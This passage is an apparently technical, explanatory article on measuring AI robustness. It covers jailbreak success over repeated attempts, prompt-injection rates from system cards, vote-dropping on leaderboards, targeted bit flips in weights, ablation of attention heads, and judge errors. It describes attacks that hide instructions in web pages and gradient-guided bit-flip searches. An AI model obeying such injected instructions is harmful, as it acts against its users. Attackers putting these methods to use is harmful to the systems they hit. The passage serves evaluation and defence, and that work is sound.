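In the second row, the vulnerable tenth of prompts has almost certainly failed by the hundredth attempt, and the other prompts never fail. If instead one prompt in 100 failed every time and the others never did, the success rate would be 1% at any number of attempts. A one-attempt rate of 1% is thus compatible with any rate from 1% to 63% at 100 attempts.

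The upper end of that range comes from putting the average $p$ into the formula for a single prompt. Because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$, this can only overestimate $S(k)$. For this reason, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which predicts how often a model solves a problem within a limited number of words, lets $p$ vary across questions according to a Beta distribution instead of using its average.

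### How exponential decay becomes a power law

For any one prompt, the chance of withstanding $k$ attempts falls exponentially as $k$ grows. Over a whole benchmark, researchers have often found a much slower decline, in proportion to a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

The Beta distribution makes the calculation easy. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, so multiplying it by $(1-p)^k$ only changes $\beta$ to $\beta+k$. The expected share of prompts that withstand all $k$ attempts is therefore

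$$1-S(k) = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation holds for large $k$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the surviving share by $10^{-0.1}$, or 0.79. In the table, the share falls from 78% at 100 attempts to 63% at 1,000.

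After $k$ attempts, nearly every prompt with $p$ well above $1/k$ has failed at least once, and nearly every prompt with $p$ well below $1/k$ has not, so the share that has never failed is roughly the share with $p$ below $1/k$. Under a Beta distribution, the density near zero behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so this share is proportional to $(1/k)^\alpha$, which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears if and only if the density near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, so the rest of the distribution hardly matters at large $k$.

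They checked this on existing data for 128 maths problems and for 159 harmful requests sent to several leading models of the time. Each problem or request followed its own exponential curve, and most of the averages followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which attacks succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request to that model succeeded within the available attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average down.

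### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Sending every prompt 1,000 times takes a lot of computation, so testers would like to use a smaller test to forecast the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The obvious method, which estimates each prompt's $p$ as its observed share of failures and puts that into $1-(1-p)^k$, can miss prompts that fail rarely. A prompt with $p = 0.005$ has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts. The estimate and the forecast are then both zero, although the prompt's true chance of failing within 1,000 attempts is 99%.

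Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduce a method called SABER that fits one Beta distribution to the failure counts of all the prompts together. The fit takes into account that some prompts with no observed failures have a small positive $p$. The method then starts from the success rate measured at $n$ attempts and extends it to $N$:

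$$1-S(N) \approx \left(1-S(n)\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 60% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts halve the remaining 40%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. A smaller $\alpha$ means the share of failed prompts grows more slowly. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but its equations are clear.

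Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. In one case, SABER predicted 74.3% and the obvious method predicted 63.4%, when the true rate was 75.2%. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

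The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the other on 75.2%. A tester who chose between them by their success rates at one attempt would have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

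### What the smaller test leaves open

Up to the number of attempts actually made, no forecast is necessary. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a prompt succeed, an unbiased estimate of its success at $k \le n$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success. For a prompt with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate at ten attempts is 19%.

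Data from $n$ attempts per prompt usually do not determine the results for more than $n$ attempts. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that different distributions of $p$ can produce exactly the same pattern of counts at $n$ attempts but different results for every larger number of attempts. Adding more prompts does not remove this ambiguity, so the tester needs more attempts per prompt.

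If $R(n)$ is the expected share of prompts that withstand $n$ attempts, then for any $k \ge n$

$$R(n)^{k/n} \;\le\; R(k) \;\le\; R(n)$$

In the SABER example, 40% of prompts withstood 100 attempts. Without assuming a Beta distribution, this figure implies only that the success rate at 1,000 attempts lies between 60% and 99.99%. The forecast of 80% is one value in that range. The full set of counts narrows the range, sometimes greatly.

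Singh and Singh measured how much ambiguity remains in practice, using public records of models attempting maths and programming tasks 10,000 times each. They worked out the range that a tester with only 16 attempts per task could have given for the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The top of the range was 1.5 times the bottom in the clearest of four cases and more than 2,600 times the bottom in the least clear. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for both models that had attempted a set of maths competition problems.

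A single unusual prompt can make a Beta forecast badly wrong. In one of the four cases, the model solved each of 126 tasks on more than a fifth of its attempts, but solved the 127th only 13 times in 10,000. The Beta forecast understated the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, because a smooth curve fitted to the other tasks assigns little probability to such a hard one.

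SABER's good results are compatible with this, because extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 is a much smaller step than from 16 to 1,000, and harmful requests may follow a Beta distribution more closely than those maths tasks did. Such a forecast is still an estimate that depends on an assumption, so a tester who has the resources should check a sample of prompts at the full number of attempts.

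Researchers can also concentrate attempts where they are most informative. According to Singh and Singh, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more attempts to hard problems, where the forecast is most uncertain. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reallocate effort within a single answer by pausing while the model is writing and continuing more often from partial answers that seem likely to end in the failure. Like importance sampling, this estimates rare failures more efficiently than plain repetition, but it does not require a separate distribution to sample from.

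### One attempt compared with 392

Published comparisons sometimes allow different numbers of attempts for each attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B. The study's researchers generated one final response to each prompt with the established attack and 392 with their own. A scoring model then picked the most harmful of the 392 to be judged.

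A prompt that fails on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts. The two figures therefore measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 tries as well.

They then repeated part of the experiment on 100 prompts, with 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The success rate for 49 attempts varied much more, because the settings changed how the successes were spread across prompts. If the 20% also holds under the original study's conditions, the supposedly weaker attack succeeded more often on a single attempt.

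A large comparison of 17 attacks on eight models had a similar problem, because it allowed each attack about 50 attempts per prompt but sent the baseline, the plain request, only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two experiments did not use identical judges, so small differences mean little, but many of the attacks apparently did no better than repeating the plain request. More attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

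### Attack rates in system cards

Some developers publish success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as a web page. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of such attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on this benchmark succeeded against that model, now an old one, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

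If every test scenario had the same $p$ of 4.7%, success at 100 attempts would be 99%, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. If attempts are independent, this predicts success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly the published figures, and the rate would then stay at 63% however many more attempts the attacker made. A power law through the last two figures instead predicts 79% at 1,000 attempts. The three published figures are not enough to tell which prediction is right.

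The rates also depend heavily on what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, the success rate without additional safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With the safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200.

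Attacks succeed less often against later models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports success rates after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are not comparable with those for Opus 4.5 at 10 or 100 attempts. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the rule of three would allow a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

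Other developers have published less. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta had published no figures for repeated attempts. A single score cannot be converted into a rate at 100 attempts, for the reasons given above.

A long run of failed attacks covers only the kinds of attack that people tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, makes this point about a case in which about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent draws from one distribution, we could be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 0.05% of the time. Willison still advises against using a model where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

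## Changing the data, the weights or the internal parts

A model that withstands every rewording of a prompt may still fail when a few bits of its memory flip. As with changes to the input, random changes to data, weights or internal parts usually do little harm. Variations within the tolerances of optical hardware are one example. A search is needed to find out whether a few chosen changes do a lot of harm.

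### Removing a few data points

To see how much a result depends on their particular data, analysts usually use the bootstrap. From a dataset of $N$ points, they draw $N$ at random with replacement, so some points appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. They recompute the result, repeat this many times and look at the spread. This random test estimates how much the result would vary from one sample to another, but it does not test the worst-case claim that no small group of points determines the result.

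The two tests differ more as the dataset grows. Suppose the result is the mean of $N$ values from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bootstrap's 95% margin is about $1.96\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Removing the largest 1% of the values lowers the mean by about $0.027\sigma$, however large $N$ is. This shift exceeds the bootstrap margin beyond about 5,300 values and is about 14 times the margin at a million values.

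*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) defines the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change that dropping at most a given share of the data can produce. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) recall in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that Broderick's team removed 15 of more than 16,500 households from the data of an influential trial of small loans and got a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Trying every group of 16 households, at one second per group, would take more than 10<sup>46</sup> years.

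The team therefore developed an approximation, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). With a final check by refitting, it works as follows:

1. Give every data point a weight $w_n$, where 1 means that the point counts fully and 0 means that it is absent. Fit the model with all weights at 1.
2. Compute the derivative of the result with respect to each weight. This influence score estimates how much the result would fall if the point were absent.
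3. Sort the scores and select the points whose removal should push the result furthest towards a reversal, up to the allowed number.
4. Add up their scores to predict the new result.
5. Drop those points, refit the model and see whether the conclusion has really changed.

With $\hat\theta$ for the result and $D$ for the set of dropped points, the prediction in step 4 is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{after}} \approx \hat\theta_{\text{before}} - \sum_{n \in D} \frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_n}$$

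### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ such that

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied AMIP to the difference between two models' scores in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. To test whether the top five could change, for instance, they compared each model in it with each model outside it, starting with the closest pairs and stopping at the first reversal. The votes they dropped could involve any models. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

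Removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a comparison, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

There are about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Refitting the ranking without each pair in turn would take 52 years at one second per fit. A tester who removed pairs at random would have almost no chance of drawing this pair.

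The table shows how many votes or matches were enough to change the leader in several datasets.

| Dataset | Total | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
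| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since the version with an AI judge is also fairly stable. The gap between the top two models probably matters too. MT-bench compares only six models, and its top two came from different companies, whereas the top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model.

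The researchers confirmed every reversal in the table by refitting the ranking without the selected votes. The method can miss reversals, however, so a smaller set of votes might also have been enough, and a ranking that passes the check could still be unstable. A two-vote reversal means that the top two models were practically tied, but it gives no reason to doubt that both were better than the model in 43rd place.

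*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* extends the test to adding and reversing votes. On Chatbot Arena and six other datasets, it found that targeted changes to less than 1% of the matches can replace the leader.

### When influence scores fail

Influence scores describe the effect of a very small change in one point's weight, and complete removal of several points can have a very different effect. Suppose 1,000 ordinary points lie exactly on the line $y=-x$, half of them at $x=1$ and half at $x=-1$, and two outliers both lie at $x=100$, $y=100$. The best line through the origin has the slope

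$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{-1{,}000+20{,}000}{1{,}000+20{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

Removing one outlier lowers the slope only to 0.82, because the other keeps it high. Removing both lowers it to −1. Statisticians call this masking. The influence scores predict a slope of 0.81 after both removals, so an analyst who relied on the prediction would conclude that the slope would stay positive. Refitting the line without the two highest-scoring points would correct the mistake here, because those points are the two outliers.

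Refitting doesn't help if the wrong points have the highest scores. In linear regression, a point's score is proportional to its residual, the vertical distance between the point and the fitted line. A point that lies far enough out can pull the line almost onto itself, which leaves it with a tiny residual and a low score. The exact effect of removing one point is its score divided by $1-h$, where the leverage $h$ measures how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself. At $h=0.999$, the score understates the effect a thousandfold, so noisy but harmless points can rank higher and AMIP may drop them instead.

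Huang, Burt and colleagues found failures of both kinds, from single extreme points and from small distant clumps, even with one explanatory variable. They also tested methods that treat the removal as an optimisation problem. NetApprox chooses a finite set of candidate coefficients and solves a linear program for each to find how little data the analyst must remove to reach it. It may remove a fraction of a point, so the analyst has to round its answer before refitting. Its running time grows steeply with the number of variables. A second method, FH-Gurobi, has a version that removes only whole points and uses an exact solver. If the solver finishes, it gives the exact answer for that regression.

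Greedy removal was the only method that passed all their tests. It drops the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates each remaining point's influence and repeats. In the example above, removing one outlier makes the other's influence obvious. Greedy removal was also sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the optimisation methods. Like any greedy search, it could still fail where no single removal has any effect.

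### Flipping bits in the weights

Radiation, faulty memory or an attacker can flip the bits that store a network's weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested a ResNet-18 for ImageNet with each weight stored as an 8-bit integer. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 labels.

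The search uses the gradient to pick the bit in each layer whose flip is likely to raise the loss most. It flips each of these bits in turn, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips the one that raised the loss most and repeats the process. Because the search is greedy and tests only the bits shortlisted by gradient, it can miss smaller sets of flips, so fewer than 13 might be enough.

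How easily a test can find a failure by flipping random bits depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical weight multiplies it by $2^{128}$, about $3\times10^{38}$. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight could make ResNet-18 useless. If that holds for every weight, one in 32 random flips makes the model useless, and 100 random trials have a 96% chance of including at least one such flip.

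In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025), flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits barely harmed many of the 48 ImageNet models tested. But flipping two chosen sign bits reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 99.8%, and flipping two in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0%.

The simplest version of this attack needs no data and never runs the network. It flips the signs of the largest weights in the early layers, where an error can spread through more of the network. In a small network called ShuffleNetV2, flipping the five largest weights across all layers reduced accuracy by only 0.39%, but flipping a single large weight in the first two layers reduced it by 93.9%. A tester who searched every layer but ranked weights only by size would have missed this failure.

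*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single chosen bit can bring a language model's accuracy close to zero. Random flips can reveal such weaknesses if each trial includes enough of them. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each bit of the small language model OPT-125M with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. In 26 of 500 trials, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. The researchers traced some of these collapses to single bits.

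If each collapse had come from a single critical bit, the 5.2% failure rate would imply about 180 critical bits among some 680 million. A single random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of hitting one. A tester who flipped one bit at a time could easily conclude that the model had no critical bits.

### How many faults to inject

Engineers who want the failure rate rather than the worst case use statistical fault injection, which is random sampling from a list of possible faults. For a list of $N$ faults, the usual sample size is

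$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{\varepsilon^2(N-1)}{z^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error, $z$ is 2.58 for 99% confidence, and $p$ is a guess at the failure rate. The cautious guess is $p=0.5$ because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, the formula then gives about 14,200 injections for 100,000 possible faults, and never more than about 16,600 however many faults are possible. The total is much larger in practice because engineers estimate a separate failure rate for each bit position in each layer.

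*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections needed by grouping the values in a network according to how much a given bit flip changes them. The method takes more samples from groups that are common or hard to predict, then weights each group's failure rate by how often its values occur. For ResNet8, a small image classifier, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier method with the same target margin of error.

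ResNet8 is small enough that the estimates could be checked against an exhaustive campaign of 9,437,184 injections. The average errors were within the one-point target, and the new method was more accurate than the older ones in the most failure-prone layers. This is good evidence for using the new method on larger networks, where an exhaustive campaign isn't feasible.

An exhaustive campaign also identifies the individual harmful faults. If a random sample gives an estimated failure rate of zero with a margin of one percentage point, as many as 94,000 of the 9.4 million possible faults could still be harmful. However, the exhaustive campaign covers only single flips and leaves about 45 trillion pairs untested.

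*ISimDL* (2023) reports that about 80% of the faults that leading guided fault-injection methods select cause errors, but that these methods reach only about 20% of the fault space. Random sampling can reach the whole space, but most of the faults it injects are harmless.

### Removing internal parts

Researchers study how a network works by ablating parts of it, which means replacing a part's output with zero, with its average output or with its output on another input. In language models, they often ablate attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Ablating randomly chosen parts can make a network look more redundant than it is.

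Suppose a model has 144 heads. One is essential and two others are backups for each other, so the model fails if it loses the essential head or both backups. Removing three random heads has a 2.1% chance of including the essential one and a 0.03% chance of including both backups, so most trials will do no harm. Removing each head by itself takes 144 runs and is certain to find the essential head. Testing all pairs takes another 10,296 runs and finds the backups.

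Real models show similar contrasts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 6%, while removing five chosen heads lowered it by about 41%. The model has 1,024 heads, so a random draw of five has only a 2.4% chance of including any of the chosen five.

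*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a study in which researchers could remove 70% to 90% of the heads in the language model BERT with little loss. It also cites a test of all 48 heads in a translation model, in which researchers found 17 whose removal substantially reduced quality. A network can lose many of its parts with little effect and still depend heavily on the rest.

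Random removal can also make a model look more fragile than a targeted test would. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing random layers could do more harm than removing the same number of chosen components. The results varied widely because some draws included critical early layers. With only three to five draws per condition, the average depended heavily on whether one of those layers was drawn.

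An average over inputs can hide damage too. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven most heavily used experts at each position in one layer of such a model. The median loss rose by less than 0.02, but at the worst-affected 5% of positions the loss rose by at least 2.6.

A ranking of single parts also depends on what the tester puts in place of the missing part. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ablated each of the 604 classes of connection in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. This exhaustive test provided a reference for a faster method that estimates the same effects from gradients. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects when they assumed the same replacement as the real ablation, an average signal from other films, but 0.13 when they assumed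 a replacement of zero.

An accurate ranking of individual components may not identify a group that works together. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looked for small sets of components that could reproduce a language model's prediction with everything else removed. A search that added back whatever the retained components depended on typically needed eight of 46,080. The eight components with the largest individual contributions were enough in 7% of cases, and eight random components were enough in none of 115 cases.

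### Parts that compensate for each other

When a tester removes one part, others may make up for the loss, so testing parts one at a time can underestimate the importance of both the removed part and its backups. A well-known example is how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

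Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in any test that examines parts one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This takes about 280 evaluations, far fewer than testing all pairs. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

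The tester has to know which main heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the compensating parts are dormant. In their account, these parts already work against the main part in the intact model, and removing the main part's signal releases that opposition. They tested this by varying the signal gradually instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, the contribution of another part $r$ should follow a straight line:

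$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means that the part opposes the signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend instead of a straight line. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 candidate parts had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach fitted the pattern.

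If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a tester can spot many compensating parts in advance, because removing one from the intact model improves the model's answers. Either way, the tester still needs to remove the main part and the compensating parts together to measure how much the model depends on the main part.

Testing pairs may not be enough either. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed when they added noise to the input, then switched them off in that order until the model collapsed. In Llama-3.2-1B, this took four neurons. They then tested every subset of the four:

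| Neurons switched off | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Testing every combination of one, two or three of these neurons would have suggested that the model could easily do without them. Qin and colleagues count about 62 million neurons in the model, which can form some $6\times10^{29}$ groups of four, so only a guided search could have found this group. In three models with at least 70 billion parameters, switching off up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually, while switching off three to seven chosen neurons reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

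Removing several parts of a model together does not always reveal damage that removing them one at a time misses. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested eight groups of three internal features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. The effect of removing all three features together averaged about 0.59 times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and it exceeded that sum in 7 of 5,000 measurements.

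The figures don't show that one feature can replace another, although Kendiukhov interprets them as redundancy. If the features were backups for each other, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as happens in GPT-2 small. Instead, their effects overlap, so removing a third feature adds little damage once two are gone. The result is evidence against hidden backups within these eight groups, but the 4,065 features active in that layer form about 11 billion possible groups of three.

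## When a search overstates vulnerability

A guided search keeps any change that raises its score, whether the score rises because of a fault in the system or a fault in the test. Suppose one of 10,000 possible changes to a sentence reverses its meaning. If a classifier correctly changes its label in response, the test will count it as a failure. A thorough search for changed labels will find that case, while a handful of random draws will probably miss it. The failures found by a stronger search therefore need more careful checking.

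### Changes that alter the right answer

*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, contains a text in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This changed the text from negative to positive, so a classifier that switched its label was right.

When people label the altered texts, the share of genuine failures varies widely between attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) presents an attack called TextFooler. Human labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time on one dataset and 85% on another. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of 378 people on texts from nine attacks. They correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, and did little better than guessing on two of the attacks. Because they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the attacks account for only about 17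 of the 28 percentage points of wrong labels on the altered texts.

An attack can raise its success rate by changing texts so much that their correct labels change too. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier of financial texts, and the model's success rate rose about eightfold. But in a small human check, only 59% of the trained model's texts kept their correct label, compared with 100% of the untrained model's. The improvement is closer to fivefold if we count only successes that kept the correct label.

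People who write the changes themselves also often alter the text's sentiment. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that only 58% of the human-written texts that fooled a classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with up to 93% for TextFooler.

The result also depends on whether the claim requires an altered text to keep its meaning or only its correct label. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), only 11% of the altered texts preserved the original meaning, according to manual scoring. A text can lose part of its meaning and still deserve the same label, so many of the other 89% could be valid tests of a claim about labels.

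A system may still be vulnerable on inputs whose failures were removed as invalid. Suppose a classifier labels every original text correctly, a search fools it on 80% of them, and readers accept 60% of the altered versions as valid. The confirmed failures then cover 48% of the texts, so worst-case accuracy is at most 52%. For another 32% of the texts, the search found only an invalid change, but it might have found a valid one if it had kept going. The tester should search those texts again with the invalid changes excluded.

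A model can look unsafe for giving ordinary answers if the test requests are invalid before anyone perturbs them. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 17 attacks that used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One of these was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be harmless in two. The comparison had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

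### How judge errors change the measured rate

A judge can turn a valid test into a false failure by mislabelling the output. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of outputs that are failures. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. Real failures contribute $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ to the measured rate $m$, and acceptable outputs contribute $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$:

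$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When failures are rare, false positives can make up most of the measured failure rate. For example, if 1% of outputs are real failures, a test with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would give a measured rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported failures would be false.

Equal overall accuracy does not make two measured rates comparable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. A tester who knows both rates can recover the true one:

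$$\alpha = \frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both systems. The tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from human labels, separately for each system and each attack. If the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR, small errors in those estimates produce large errors in $\alpha$.

The choice of judge has reversed a published comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, with a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

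### False positives over many attempts

Measuring success at $k$ attempts makes judge errors more serious, because one false positive is enough to count a goal as broken. Suppose that no output is harmful and that the judge wrongly marks each one as harmful with probability $f$, independently of the others. The formula for repeated attempts, with $f$ in place of $p$, then gives the chance of at least one false success. For $f = 0.01$ and 50 attempts, it is

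$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge with a 1% false positive rate could report successful attacks on about 39% of goals when none had succeeded. Extra attempts add fewer false successes if the judge always makes its mistakes on the same few goals.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared judges on real outputs, using 50 harmful requests, eight attacks and three small models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model with detailed scoring instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found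 that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

A judge can also miss successful attacks. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave a success rate of zero for an attack that asks for a story within a story, while the language model gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the language model's judgements against independent labels, so neither figure is certain.

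In a second experiment, the researchers sent each request, unaltered, 100 times to Llama 2. The keyword judge counted a success for every request, and the language-model judge for half of them. One of the researchers, reading the responses informally, counted a success for about 42%. When each request was sent only once, none of the three had counted any successes. The keyword judge overstated the vulnerability, but much of the increase seems to be real.

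### Human checks of flagged answers

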